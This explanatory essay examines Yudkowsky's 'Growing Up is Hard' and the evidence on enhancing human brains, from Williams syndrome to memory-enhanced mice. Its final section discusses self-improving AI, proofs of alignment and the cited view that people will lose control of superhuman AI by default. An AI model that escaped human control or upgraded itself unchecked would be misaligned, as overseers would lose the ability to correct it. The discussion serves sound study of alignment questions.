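# Yudkowsky's "Growing Up is Hard" and the dangers of upgrading human minds quickly

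## Why Yudkowsky thinks human brains are not built to be upgraded

"Growing Up is Hard" is a short essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and artificial intelligence researcher, about why it would be difficult to make people more intelligent by altering their brains. He published it on 4 January 2009 on Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky had helped found what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and he is best known for his warnings about superintelligent machines. He is also a transhumanist, meaning he thinks it would be good for people to outgrow their present biological limits. He does not dispute that aim in the essay, but complains to fellow transhumanists who talk about becoming a hundred times as smart as if this were only a matter of scale.

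"Growing Up is Hard" is part of a series of posts from December 2008 and January 2009 on what Yudkowsky called Fun Theory, an attempt to say what would make a very long and technologically unlimited life worth living. Part of the background is Friendly AI, his name for a superintelligent AI built to act in ways that are good for people by their own values. People in such a future might want to grow as well as keep living, and Yudkowsky considers what growing would involve. He discusses intelligence enhancement in the narrow sense of raising a person's mental abilities by changing the brain or the genes that build it, which excludes teaching and better habits of thought.

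### The argument step by step

Human brains differ from those of other apes largely in the relative size of the frontal cortex, the region behind the forehead, but Yudkowsky sees a reason to doubt that it should be enlarged further. The reason comes from the account of human evolution he took from the anthropologist Terrence Deacon's book *The Symbolic Species*. A larger frontal cortex adds computing capacity, but it also changes which signals prevail when brain regions compete for control of attention and behaviour. Enlarging one region therefore reduces the influence of the others, even if no one intends it. Yudkowsky's main example is Williams syndrome, a genetic condition in which the frontal cortex keeps its size while other parts of the brain shrink.

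The example rests on a general claim about how natural selection acts on a brain. A mutation that alters one region spreads if its carriers leave more descendants, and in every carrier that region works alongside the rest of a human brain. Selection therefore never tests a region by itself. Biologists use the phrase "environment of evolutionary adaptedness" for the conditions in which a species evolved and to which it is suited. Yudkowsky applied the phrase to the parts of the brain, treating the rest of the present brain as each part's environment. A region may depend on the strength, timing or chemistry of its neighbours' signals, and it has not evolved to work with neighbours that behave differently.

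Yudkowsky accepted that thousands of generations of hominid evolution had made the brain sturdy, but only under conditions that actually occurred. The brain tolerates the loss of a single neuron, for example, which is a kind of damage that brains have always suffered. It can withstand new conditions only by luck, when a simple solution to old problems happens to cover a new one. The ancestral range is the set of structures, chemistry and conditions in which selection has tested human brains. Yudkowsky thought its edge was close, and pointed to psychosis, which he believed a slight chemical imbalance could bring on.

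Yudkowsky also asks whether a second change would work after the first, and whether four would work together. The sixth might reveal that the first five had exhausted the brain's capacity to adjust. He gives no figures, but invented ones can show how much this could matter. If each of six changes has a 0.9 chance of succeeding, whatever came before it, the chance that all six succeed is 0.9⁶, or 53%. If each change instead uses up some of the brain's remaining tolerance, so that the chance of success falls steadily from 0.9 for the first to 0.4 for the sixth, the chance that all six succeed is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 6%. The first change is equally safe in both cases, so its success would not show which one applied. The number of pairs of changes that have to be compatible also grows, from six pairs with four changes to fifteen with six.

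Yudkowsky concludes that the brain has no single setting that would raise intelligence while everything else kept pace. He thinks deciding what to grow into is about as hard as designing a new intelligent species, and harder in one respect, because the designer has to start from an existing brain. A very large jump made all at once would also amount to erasing the person and replacing them with someone else. He does not call enhancement impossible. In AI-guided enhancement, a Friendly AI that understands the brain it is changing might plan and carry out the work. In unassisted enhancement, people might proceed by trial and error without superintelligent help, which he describes as a race against madness. One danger of unassisted enhancement is goal drift, in which changes to the brain gradually alter what a person wants and the person may not notice.

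### Algernon's Law and the evolutionary heuristic

Yudkowsky (1996) had stated this idea more than twelve years earlier in *Algernon's Law*, a web page he wrote at seventeen and revised in 1999. The law holds that any simple major enhancement of human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage. It is named after the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story "Flowers for Algernon", whose surgically raised intelligence does not last. Yudkowsky reasons that the human brain grew so quickly that mutations must once have been able to produce large improvements, but these seem to have stopped, leaving at best a slow increase. The brain therefore appears to be at a local optimum, a design that any small change makes worse even if some larger set of changes would make it better. A simple mutation that greatly raised intelligence would probably have arisen by now, and it would have spread if it had no drawbacks.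 Since none has spread, any such mutation must reduce survival or reproduction.

The young Yudkowsky drew a much more optimistic conclusion from this than the older one did. His page was a guide to raising intelligence through brain surgery, and it listed ways around the law. A person might accept a general loss of ability in exchange for one extraordinary talent. Engineers could combine changes that are harmful on their own but compensate for one another, which evolution would need aeons to do. And what benefits our genes does not always benefit us. Yudkowsky compared the law to Murphy's Law, which engineers need to know even though it has exceptions, and warned that "it can't be outwitted by accident".

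The law and the later essay support each other less than they may seem to, because they cover different kinds of changes. Algernon's Law covers changes that mutation could easily have produced, such as a slight rise in a natural brain chemical of the kind a drug might cause, and infers from their absence that they have a hidden drawback. The essay's main argument covers changes that push the brain outside the ancestral range, such as doubling the size of the frontal cortex, which selection has never had the chance to reject. A reader can therefore doubt one argument and accept the other.

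By 2009 Yudkowsky was pointing readers to a more careful version of the law, the evolutionary heuristic in *The Wisdom of Nature* (2008). Its authors were the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and his colleague Sandberg. The heuristic tests a proposed enhancement by asking why evolution has not already made the change. If nobody can think of a plausible answer, that is a warning that the change may have a serious side effect nobody has foreseen. A good answer removes the warning. Bostrom and Sandberg recognise three kinds of good answer: the trade-offs may have changed since our ancestors' time, evolution may have favoured something other than what we value, or the trait may have been beyond evolution's reach. Yudkowsky said only that the heuristic might or might not turn out to be a good one. Readers who argued with him in the comments gave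 answers of all three kinds, mostly without using the heuristic's vocabulary.

### Cheap food, larger heads and the interests of genes

Several readers pointed to drawbacks that used to be serious and no longer are. According to Bostrom and Sandberg, the brain makes up 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, and in newborns it takes 60% of total metabolism. A brain that used more energy would have been dangerous for a forager with an uncertain food supply, but most people in rich countries could simply eat more. Yudkowsky asked why, if memory drugs have no drawbacks, the brain does not already make more of the chemical they boost. One reader suggested that the extra demand for resources was the reason. Another doubted that this could be the explanation every time, and added that burning more energy might speed up ageing.

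The other trade-off that has changed is the limit birth places on head size. A baby's head has to fit through a pelvis that upright walking keeps narrow, but caesarean delivery removes much of that limit. Bostrom and Sandberg therefore approve in principle of treatments that would moderately increase brain growth in the womb or prolong it in infancy. They are warier of stimulants that reduce the need for sleep, because sleep does more than save energy and nobody fully understands its other functions.

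These objections work well against Algernon's Law, since they explain why a trait is absent without assuming any hidden harm, but they are much weaker against the essay's main argument. Caesarean delivery removes one reason heads stayed small, but a brain grown to fill a larger head might still not work well, because its regions would have to function together at sizes they never had in earlier generations.

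A broader objection was that selection favours having children, not being intelligent. One reader called the evolutionary argument completely true but really weak. In full, he wrote, the argument is that no easy change without side effects would lead someone raised in a Stone Age band of hunter-gatherers to have more children. Hardly anyone who wants to be more intelligent wants it for that reason. Another reader imagined gene variants that produce a genius who wants only one child. Selection would remove those variants, but the genius might not mind having them. Bostrom and Sandberg accept this reply only if its proponent can name the effect that reduces fitness and judges it worth bearing. Contraception easily meets that condition, but a general assurance that selection favoured offspring over intelligence does not, since the unknown effect could be a smaller family or epilepsy. Besides,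 the failures that worry Yudkowsky most, such as insanity, are bad for reproduction as well as by our own standards.

Commenters also disagreed about goal drift. One observed that people's values change throughout life without surgery and that people tend to be pleased with the result, so they would presumably not mind if an upgrade changed their values too. Others replied that acquiring new values through experience is very different from deleting one's capacity for empathy. Satisfaction afterwards is also a poor test, since a man who had removed his own intelligence would not regret it either.

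Bostrom and Sandberg describe three obstacles that put some traits beyond evolution's reach. First, organisms cannot make some things, such as silicon chips to assist their neurons. Second, some improvements require an intermediate change for the worse. People might be better off without an appendix, for example, but a smaller appendix becomes infected more easily, so selection does not favor gradual shrinkage. Third, some improvements need more time. A mutation that raises fitness by 0.1% would take 9,200 generations, or about 230,000 years, to go from 0.01% of a population to half of it. One of Yudkowsky's readers proposed taking advantage of this slowness by finding out which combinations of existing genes usually go with high intelligence and giving them to many children at once. This would stay closer to the ancestral range than redesigning the cortex, because selection has already tested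 each variant in many brains, though not the most extreme combinations.

Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021) update the heuristic in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*. They stress that an enhancement which passes has escaped only one special reason for pessimism, and can still fail through any number of incidental side effects. They also deny assuming that evolution's designs are optimal. Someone who overrates evolution will get too many warnings from the heuristic, but can trust a pass all the more. The heuristic has no way of handling a series of changes, because it assesses one proposed change to an otherwise normal human being. By Yudkowsky's sixth change, the person would already have been abnormal for several changes.

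### Modularity, robustness and uniform scaling

Three further objections concern how much the brain's parts depend on one another. The first reader to raise modularity noted that evolution tends to produce bodies with fairly separate parts, because such parts can vary without upsetting everything else. This is why surgeons can transplant kidneys, even though transplants played no part in our evolution. Yudkowsky leaned the same way in 1996, when he expected few mechanisms to be so interdependent that they would hinder further evolution, and called the brain very modular in its older functions. But on the same page he suspected that the mind depends on a particular division of resources, in which case building up one ability at the expense of others could do more harm than good.

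A kidney transplant replaces one human kidney with another, so it is weak evidence about what happens when a part has new properties. Still, the objection is partly right. Yudkowsky wrote that every part of the brain depends on all the surrounding parts working a certain way. If that were strictly true, no mutation affecting a single region could ever have been useful, and the human brain could not have evolved. The dependence must be a matter of degree, and it probably varies a good deal between parts.

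Another reader denied that living systems are so sensitive to exact chemical concentrations, and quoted the systems biologist Hiroaki Kitano, who wrote in 2007 that robustness is one of their fundamental characteristics. Kitano defines robustness as the ability to maintain a function despite disturbances, and he insists that one must specify which function and which disturbances. His measure can be put as a sum:

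R = Σ ψ(p) × D(p)

Here p is a disturbance, ψ(p) is the probability that it occurs, and D(p) is how well the system still performs when it does. In these terms, Yudkowsky's point is that a disturbance our ancestors never faced had a probability of zero, so the brain's performance under it added nothing to R, and selection could not improve that performance. A brain may therefore have a very high R and still fail when a surgeon does something new to it.

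Kitano also thinks that making a system more robust in one respect tends to make it more fragile in another. An airliner with electronic controls can withstand most component failures but not a total loss of electrical power, which would not have affected the Wright brothers' plane. Control engineers can prove a version of this trade-off for certain feedback systems. *An engineering viewpoint on biological robustness* (2016) works through a model in which feedback steadies a population of cells. Stronger feedback damps slow fluctuations better but amplifies medium-frequency ones. A weighted sum of the logarithm of the system's sensitivity over all frequencies stays constant however strong the feedback is, so reducing fragility at some frequencies increases it at others. In *Fragility Limits Performance in Complex Networks*, Pasqualetti, Zhao and colleagues (2020) found a related trade-off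 in large networks with linear dynamics. These networks can be robust to changes in their connections or efficient at handling signals, but they can't fully achieve both. Brains are not linear, so these results only suggest that brains face similar trade-offs.

*Debunking the idea of biological optimisation* (2024), a viewpoint from plant science, argues that evolution works like a series of stress tests and that plants are very robust because they are not very efficient. If something similar is true of brains, they are not at peak performance, and there may be more room for added intelligence than Algernon's Law suggests. But the gain would reduce their robustness, which Yudkowsky was afraid of using up. The reader who had quoted Kitano concluded, also in the essay's favour, that a system that resists accidental imbalance will resist deliberate imbalance as well.

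The most serious challenge came from Robin Hanson, who had just spent weeks debating the future of AI with Yudkowsky on the same blog. Hanson thought it fairly obvious that one could speed up all parts of a brain in the same proportion. He also thought that adding neurons in the same proportion everywhere was a good bet, and that one could then search for better relative sizes. Evolution had only a limited number of slow components to work with, he argued, so the fact that it didn't produce faster or larger brains is no evidence that they wouldn't work.

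For speed, this seems right in principle. If every process inside the brain runs twice as fast, the parts still interact exactly as before, so their interdependence gives no reason to expect trouble. But the brain's timing relative to the outside world changes. A reader pointed out that the brain has no single clock and that learning may depend on fixed intervals between events, which would now seem twice as long. The larger difficulty is that nobody knows how to speed up living neurons uniformly. Another reader took Hanson to be thinking of brains already copied into computers, where the change would be much easier to make. Uniform acceleration is therefore an exception to Yudkowsky's argument, but surgeons and geneticists have no way to use it.

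Enlarging every brain region by the same factor keeps the regions in proportion but changes the wiring between them. Doubling the neurons in every region roughly quadruples the number of possible pairs, so either each neuron reaches about half as large a share of the brain as before, or it needs twice as many connections. At the same density, distances also grow by about a quarter, so signals take longer to arrive. In *New report*, the announcement of a 2013 paper on machine intelligence, Yudkowsky later interpreted the fossil record as suggesting that hominid brains grew because extra size began to improve fitness more, presumably thanks to better wiring. If so, their growth would be weak evidence of what size achieves on its own. Hanson's plan remains possible, but the search he wanted to carry out afterwards would have to cover wiring as well as size, which brings back the trial and error.

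The claim that successive changes use up the brain's tolerance has the least support. A reader who joined the discussion later argued that the brain might instead adapt to a slightly enlarged frontal cortex within a few years and be ready for another small step, since some people regain abilities after severe brain damage and idle regions can take on other work. On the illustrative figures above, the odds for six changes would be 53% with full recovery between steps and 6% with none. Yudkowsky wanted a "gradual, incremental path", but his stated reason was that the person should remain the same person, and he didn't say how fast the changes should come. We can't use evolutionary reasoning to choose between the two figures, because none of our ancestors went through six such changes in one lifetime.

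## What altered brains, animal experiments and genetics show

Evidence about how much change a brain can tolerate has to come from atypical brains. Yudkowsky cited two clinical cases, Williams syndrome and psychosis, and researchers know much more about both than they did in 2009. But illness is only indirect evidence about enhancement, and experiments meant to improve an animal's brain are closer to what he warned about.

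### Williams syndrome

About one baby in 7,500 has Williams syndrome, caused by the loss of one copy of 26 to 28 neighbouring genes on chromosome 7. *Modeling Williams syndrome from a neurodevelopmental perspective* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts the average IQ of people with the syndrome between 50 and 60. They have particular trouble with shapes and spatial layout. They are often anxious, yet they seek out company and show little fear of strangers.

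Deacon explained this mixture by the brain's altered proportions. The spatial difficulties are easy to explain because the parietal cortex, towards the back of the head, handles shapes. Sociability and fluent speech are harder to explain because no part of the cortex has grown. Deacon attributed the sociability to relatively stronger frontal signals, and Yudkowsky suggested that speech might then get extra exercise at the expense of other abilities.

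Brain scans confirm part of Deacon's picture of an ordinary frontal cortex in a shrunken brain, but the picture is too simple. *3D pattern of brain abnormalities in Williams syndrome visualized using tensor-based morphometry* compared 41 adults with the syndrome and 39 without it. The brains of those with the syndrome were 10–15% smaller, but their frontal lobes and cerebellum were less reduced than the brain as a whole. Meda, Pryweller and Thornton-Wells (2012), in *Regional Brain Differences in Cortical Thickness, Surface Area and Subcortical Volume*, compared 31 people with the syndrome and 50 without. They measured the cortex's area and thickness separately and adjusted for the space inside the skull. Several frontal regions had lost surface area, and one of the clearest losses anywhere was in the right pars triangularis, low in the frontal lobe. Its F-statistic, which is higher when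 the difference between groups is clearer, was 33, against about 40 for the upper parietal cortex. Some frontal cortex was also thicker than normal, so a scan that measures only volume could miss the lost area. *Decreased Neuron Density and Increased Glia Density in the Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* examined tissue under the microscope and found fewer neurons than normal in a given volume of one frontal region.

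The friendliness may even have the opposite cause. Meda and colleagues describe earlier imaging work in which the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, did not act in the usual way to restrain the amygdala, which helps the brain respond to threats. On that account, people with the syndrome approach strangers because one frontal signal is too weak.

Experiments on mice provide the best evidence against an explanation based on brain size. In the experiments that Chen and colleagues review, mice missing one copy of a single gene from the region, *Gtf2i*, were unusually sociable even though their brains were of normal volume. Mice missing one copy of the roughly half of the region that contains *Gtf2i* also spent extra time near other mice, and their brains were nearly normal in size, with a slight reduction only in females. Mice missing one copy of the other half had brains almost 10% smaller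 but showed less consistent social changes. These results show that sociability can rise without a shrunken brain, but they do not rule out Deacon's explanation, because whole-brain volume could hide a shift in proportions.

The language evidence fits Yudkowsky's description even less well. He wrote that people with Williams syndrome often speak early. *Early Communicative Development in Williams Syndrome* puts their first words at around 22 months, compared with 9 to 12 months typically. Villatte, Lacroix and colleagues (2025), in *Music and Language in Williams Syndrome*, describe their language as good relative to overall intellectual ability but "far from being fully preserved". Their vocabulary is weaker than that of typical people, though stronger than that of people with other cognitive disabilities. Comparisons with Down syndrome had also made their grammar look better than it is,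 according to *Narrative microstructure and macrostructure in adolescents with Down syndrome and Williams syndrome*.

Villatte and colleagues suspect that interest in language stands out more than skill at it. That is compatible with Yudkowsky's idea that something steers attention towards words, but it would remove the most striking part of his example, an ability raised above normal by an imbalance elsewhere.

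### An extra copy of the same genes

Some people have three copies of this stretch of chromosome 7 instead of the usual two, which raises the dose of each gene in it by about half. The deletion that causes Williams syndrome halves the dose. If the usual dose is close to the best one, both changes should do harm.

*Children with 7q11.23 duplication syndrome* (2015) tested 63 children with an extra copy of the 7q11.23 region of chromosome 7. Their median general ability score was 85, against a population average of 100. Speech sound disorders affected 82% of them and social phobia 50%. Children missing a copy of the region chatter to strangers, but 29% of the children with an extra copy had selective mutism, meaning they regularly failed to speak in some social situations. *7q11.23 Duplication Syndrome*, an entry in GeneReviews, an online reference for doctors, reports that 19% of children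 with the duplication met the criteria for autism after a full assessment.

The two conditions also show opposite effects in cells. *Multiscale modeling uncovers 7q11.23 copy number variation–dependent changes in ribosomal biogenesis* compared neurons grown from stem cells with one, two or three copies of the 7q11.23 region. Of the genes whose activity changed, 85% changed in opposite directions in the deletion and the duplication. A small brain-scan study of 19 children with the deletion and 7 with the duplication, covered by the autism news site Spectrum, also found opposite trends in the size of several brain structures.

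This is good evidence for an optimum, but rather poor evidence for a narrow one. Most school-age children with the duplication score in the low average to average range, and a few reach the superior range. About 27% of people diagnosed with it have a parent who has it too. Doctors usually find the duplication while investigating delayed development or autism, so the published samples probably leave out many of the mildest cases. Raising the dose of more than two dozen genes by half lowers the median IQ by about 15 points, which is a serious loss, but the brain still functions.

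### Psychosis and the chemistry of the brain

Yudkowsky's other clinical case was psychosis, for which he mentioned the two leading hypotheses, too much dopamine in one part of the brain and too little glutamate activity in another. Evidence partly supports both. On average, people with schizophrenia make and release more dopamine than healthy people in the striatum, deep in the brain, although many of them fall within the healthy range. Drugs that block dopamine receptors relieve delusions and hallucinations in many patients.

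The case for glutamate relies heavily on ketamine, an anaesthetic that blocks the NMDA receptor, one of glutamate's main receptors. In 1994 researchers at Yale gave ketamine to 19 healthy volunteers in doses too low to make them unconscious. At the higher dose the volunteers briefly had symptoms like those of schizophrenia, including suspicion and disordered thinking. Neither neurotransmitter fully explains the illness. In 2024 American regulators approved a schizophrenia drug that acts mainly on receptors for acetylcholine.

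Ketamine can make a healthy person psychotic within an hour, but it changes brain chemistry a great deal. Stimulants for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder are better evidence about slight changes. They raise dopamine signalling, and millions of people take them. A 2019 analysis of American insurance records followed about 220,000 people aged 13 to 25 who had started one, and about one in 660 developed a new psychosis, though some of them would have become ill anyway.

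So most brains tolerate a moderate change in dopamine, but a small minority do not. Yudkowsky inferred from the existence of psychosis that the human brain has little margin for error, but about 3% of people have a psychotic disorder in their lifetime, which suggests that this margin varies greatly from person to person. An enhancement could pass a trial in a few hundred volunteers and still be dangerous for more vulnerable people.

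The vulnerability also seems to involve how the brain grows, as well as its chemistry. *Penetrance of Neurodevelopmental Copy Number Variants* studied the brain scans of 398 people who carried any of 36 rare DNA deletions or duplications. Variants that carried a higher risk of schizophrenia were associated with a smaller cortical surface, most clearly at the back of the brain. A gradual difference in how the brain is built is harder to spot than a wrong level of one chemical, so this finding supports Yudkowsky's worry about hidden damage better than his remark about dopamine does.

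### Mice with better memories

The best-known attempt to build a cleverer animal altered the NMDA receptor, which ketamine blocks. This receptor responds strongly when two signals arrive close together, which helps to strengthen the connection between the neurons involved. NR2B, one of its possible components, keeps it open longer, so signals can arrive further apart and still count as simultaneous. The receptor normally stays open longer in young animals than in adults. In 1999 researchers at Princeton reported that mice engineered to make extra NR2B in their forebrains learned faster and remembered longer as adults.

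Rats genetically engineered to have extra NR2B also had better memory, according to *Genetic Enhancement of Memory and Long-Term Potentiation but Not CA1 Long-Term Depression* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2009). Connections in their hippocampus, a region essential to forming memories, strengthened more readily, while the process that weakens these connections was unchanged.

A drawback of the extra NR2B was that the mice reacted more strongly than other mice after an injury that caused inflammation, though they reacted normally to brief pain. *Investigation of Molecular Mechanism of Chronic Pain in the Anterior Cingulate Cortex* reports that the difference appeared in the last phase of the response to a formalin injection. After a longer-lasting irritant, the mice were still unusually sensitive to touch on the third day. The extra NR2B had strengthened signals in forebrain areas that process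 pain, and blocking NR2B there with drugs reduces the sensitivity.

Other memory-enhancing mutations have a different drawback. *Genes and signaling pathways involved in memory enhancement in mutant mice* describes mice with more of an enzyme called AC1. These mice recognised objects better than normal mice but were slower to unlearn a fear once the danger had passed.

These are the hidden drawbacks that people using Bostrom and Sandberg's heuristic would look for, and a memory test alone would have missed them. They are also specific and fairly easy to understand, because a receptor that strengthens connections will do so in pain circuits as well as memory circuits. A surgeon or geneticist who could confine the change to one region might avoid the problem. Yudkowsky expected things to "just plain break" outside the ancestral range, and these mice did not. But they may not have left that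 range in the relevant sense, since *NMDA Receptor Dependent Long-term Potentiation in Chronic Pain* describes the extra NR2B as reversing a normal developmental change. The adult mice regained something like a juvenile setting, which natural selection had already tested in young mice.

### A human gene for a larger cortex

A closer test of Yudkowsky's main example would be to enlarge the cortex itself. Humans have a gene, *ARHGAP11B*, that makes the fetal brain produce more of the cells from which neurons develop. Chimpanzees lack it because it arose about five million years ago, after our ancestors had separated from theirs.

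*Expression of human specific ARHGAP11B in mice* (2021) reports on mice that made the protein of ARHGAP11B, a gene found only in humans, at natural levels. Their neocortex, the large outer part of the brain, was bigger than normal and had more neurons in its upper layers, and both differences lasted into adulthood. The mice also had more flexible memories and were less anxious. Kalebic, Gilardi and colleagues found in *Human-specific ARHGAP11B induces hallmarks of neocortical expansion in developing ferret neocortex* (2018) that the gene prolonged the period in which ferrets' neurons form and, as in the mice, added neurons to the upper layers.

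The mice count against the strongest form of the essay's argument. They received a larger neocortex without any matching redesign of the rest of the brain, yet they still functioned and did better on at least one kind of mental task. Their brains must have adjusted to the extra neurons as they grew, and an adult whose cortex was enlarged by surgery would have less opportunity for that. The mice's lower anxiety is also not clearly a benefit, since a less fearful mouse might do badly in the wild, where it would face predators.

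Nobody yet knows how a primate given the gene would behave. MPI-CBG, a Max Planck institute in Dresden, worked with Japanese researchers to put it into marmosets, which are small monkeys. MPI-CBG's *Evolutionary key for a bigger brain* describes fetuses with a larger and thicker neocortex, folded where a marmoset's is normally smooth. The researchers examined the brains 50 days before the usual date of birth. They took much the same view of the risk as Yudkowsky had, and thought it would be wrong to let the animals be born before knowing how the gene affected fetal development, given the "potential unforeseeable consequences" for brain function.

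### Drugs that boost acetylcholine

The memory drugs that made Yudkowsky suspicious boost acetylcholine, and experiments on healthy people suggest why the brain does not already make more of it. Donepezil, an Alzheimer's drug, slows the breakdown of acetylcholine. In 2002 Stanford researchers trained 18 pilots in a flight simulator, then gave half of them donepezil and half a placebo for 30 days. The pilots on donepezil kept their new skills better. The trial was tiny, and others in healthy people have had mixed results.

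The timing of acetylcholine seems to matter as much as the amount. Its level is high while a person is awake and learning, and falls during deep sleep, when the brain stabilises recent memories of facts and events. German researchers reported in 2004 that when they raised it during deep sleep, sleep no longer gave healthy volunteers its usual help in remembering word pairs. A brain that produced more acetylcholine around the clock might therefore learn better by day and lose the gain at night. Yudkowsky's suspicion was sound in this case, but a short-acting drug taken in the morning could be enough to avoid the problem.

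### Genes for intelligence and the lessons of breeding

Gene variants that go with higher intelligence tend slightly to go with a lower risk of schizophrenia. If higher intelligence usually came with a more fragile brain, these variants should instead raise the risk of mental illness. A 2018 study of about 270,000 people found a genetic correlation of about −0.2 between intelligence and schizophrenia. Genetic correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how far the same variants affect two traits in the same direction. The study also found a positive genetic correlation between intelligence and long life.

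Autism is an exception, with a positive genetic correlation of about 0.2. One of Yudkowsky's readers had guessed that some autism comes from "overclocking" the brain, but the correlation is too weak to support much of that theory. Genetic correlations can also arise because people choose partners like themselves, or because families pass on advantages along with genes, so none of these correlations is proof that a variant has both effects.

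A plausible reason for the generally favourable pattern is that many variants that lower intelligence slightly damage the body as a whole. Avoiding them would move a person towards a healthy version of the existing design, not beyond it. Breeding experiments show what happens when selection goes beyond the existing design. Researchers in Sweden bred guppies for large or small brains, and after two generations the groups differed by about 9% in relative brain size. Large-brained females did better in a test of telling numbers apart, but the large-brained fish also had smaller guts and fewer young, the sort of trade-off that Algernon's Law predicts.

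Chickens show how far selection can change a trait. Researchers at the University of Alberta raised a 1957 strain, a 1978 strain and a commercial 2005 strain on the same feed. At eight weeks the birds averaged about 0.9, 1.8 and 4.2 kilograms. Breeders moved body weight far outside its original range without needing to understand the genes involved. As a result, modern meat chickens are prone to lameness and heart failure, and farmers have to ration breeding birds' food to keep them healthy and fertile.

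Supporters of genetic enhancement can cite the chickens' growth, and Yudkowsky's supporters can cite their lameness. But unlike a person altering their own brain, breeders could discard the birds that did worst in every generation and breed from those in which the rest of the body had kept up with the growth.

### Small, large and repeated changes

The evidence is most informative about small changes within the human range. People vary widely in intelligence, and the most intelligent are not generally more prone to physical or mental illness than the rest. Drugs and single genes can shift memory a little, with drawbacks that researchers can often identify. This evidence doesn't suggest that every small change is dangerous, though a small trial can miss a harm that affects one person in several hundred.

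There is less evidence about single large changes, and it comes mostly from animals. The *ARHGAP11B* mice are the best case for optimism, but they provide little evidence about human brains, which already have that gene and would have to grow beyond any size at which they have worked before. No experiment has given an adult human a much larger frontal cortex, so Yudkowsky's central example remains untested.

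Yudkowsky worried most about many changes made in sequence, and there is almost no evidence on that. Mice missing different parts of the Williams syndrome region provide a hint, because researchers can combine the losses in one animal. Chen and colleagues report that mice with both halves of the region affected had brains 14% smaller than normal and did worse on tests of grip and balance than mice with only one half affected. The crossing had removed both copies of one gene, *Limk1*, whereas patients lose only one, which may explain what looks like accumulating damage. When another laboratory deleted one copy of the whole region, the brains weighed about 9% less than normal, which is roughly the reduction in volume from losing the second half alone.

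By contrast, verapamil, a heart drug, and curcumin, a compound found in turmeric, each did nothing for the same mice when given alone, but five weeks of both together improved their symptoms. Two changes can therefore succeed where one fails, as the young Yudkowsky expected when he listed ways around Algernon's Law, but this was a repair to a damaged brain. To learn whether improvements use up a healthy brain's tolerance, someone would have to add them one at a time to the same kind of animal and test for pain, fear and seizures as well as memory after each addition. They could start by adding extra NR2B to mice that already carry *ARHGAP11B*.

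## How fast minds should grow after Friendly AI

Yudkowsky hoped a superintelligence could plan upgrades that people could not safely plan themselves. Nobody can test this yet, so arguments for it rely on thought experiments and judgements about what makes a life worth living.

"Growing Up is Hard" spends only one paragraph on AI-guided enhancement. In that paragraph, a Friendly AI first works out what the person would want if they understood the possibilities. It then studies their neurons closely enough to predict what a change would do, but not so closely that its model becomes a second conscious person. It judges the results by the person's own values. When it upgrades one part of the brain, it also adjusts the five things that depend on that part and the twenty that depend on those five. It keeps the steps small so that the person remains the same person.

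Each part of the brain is adapted to the others, which is the problem the extra adjustments are meant to solve. In Yudkowsky's example, one upgrade becomes 26 coordinated changes. Even if each change had only two possible settings, there would be about 67 million combinations, far too many to try on people, so the AI would have to know in advance which ones work.

### Guaranteed upgrades

The AI would also have to become superintelligent without going wrong itself. Yudkowsky imagined a modular, cleanly designed AI that could make a billion upgrades to itself in a row with "deterministic guarantees of correctness". It would need such guarantees because if each upgrade had an independent one-in-a-billion chance of failing, there would be only a 37% chance that all of them succeeded.

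The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a formal model of such a system in 2003. *Goedel Machines* describes a program that rewrites its own code, including the part that searches for proofs, only after proving that the rewrite is useful.

One of Yudkowsky's readers doubted that an intelligent system could have guarantees like these. The reader cited Turing's result that no program can determine whether every possible program will halt. The reader also cited Gödel's result that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unproved. Yudkowsky answered with a related result, Rice's theorem, which implies that no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program outputs 5. He wrote that we can still know that 2 + 3 = 5 because we work with specially chosen code that we understand.

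Yudkowsky was right about the theorems. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, argue that no procedure can check whether an arbitrary AI behaves as its makers intend, but that engineers could build AIs with that property from operations already proved safe. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) is much more pessimistic but also accepts that some restricted systems may be easy to verify. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) uses Gödel's theorem to argue that some AIs will be safe even though a given formal system cannot prove it. An AI that required proof of safety before each upgrade would therefore have to reject some good ones, which would slow it down without making it dangerous.

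The same reader made a better objection, that an AI might prove a new module for multiplying huge numbers is correct, but the module might still not improve the whole system once it interacts with everything else in an unpredictable world. This matters even more for brains, because nobody designed them. However clean its own code is, the AI would have to rely on predictions about the patient's brain.

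Recent work on self-improving AI has moved from proof towards testing. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) calls the demand for proof impractical, and describes coding agents that edit their own code and keep the versions that do well in experiments. The trained models they run on stay frozen, as *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) offers a weaker substitute for proof, in which the system accepts an update only if the evidence for it is strong enough. The permitted error shrinks over time so that the risk of ever accepting a useless or harmful update stays below a chosen limit. In theory, this deals with the billion-step problem, but only for whatever the tests measure, and it is hard to write a test for what is good for a person by their own values.

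Today's leading AI systems are also far from the clean design Yudkowsky had in mind. Developers train them by adjusting billions of numbers together until the whole system performs well. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares argue, among other things, that modern AI is "grown not crafted", as Mind Matters (2025) summarises it. Training fits each part of a network to the others as they are, which is the feature that worried Yudkowsky in brains. Such an AI might learn enough neuroscience to plan upgrades, but its makers could not prove that the plans were for the patient's good. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the two men expect that people will lose control of superhuman AI by default. The guided route of 2009 therefore depends on a kind of AI that the leading developers are not building.

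### A minimum and a maximum pace

Even with a trustworthy AI, people would have to decide how fast to grow. Yudkowsky discussed the pace of growth in other Fun Theory posts. The reading list *Original Sequences* places "Growing Up is Hard" 17th of the 26 posts in that series. In earlier posts on the list, he argues that people with very long lives would need to keep growing, and this essay explains why that would be difficult.

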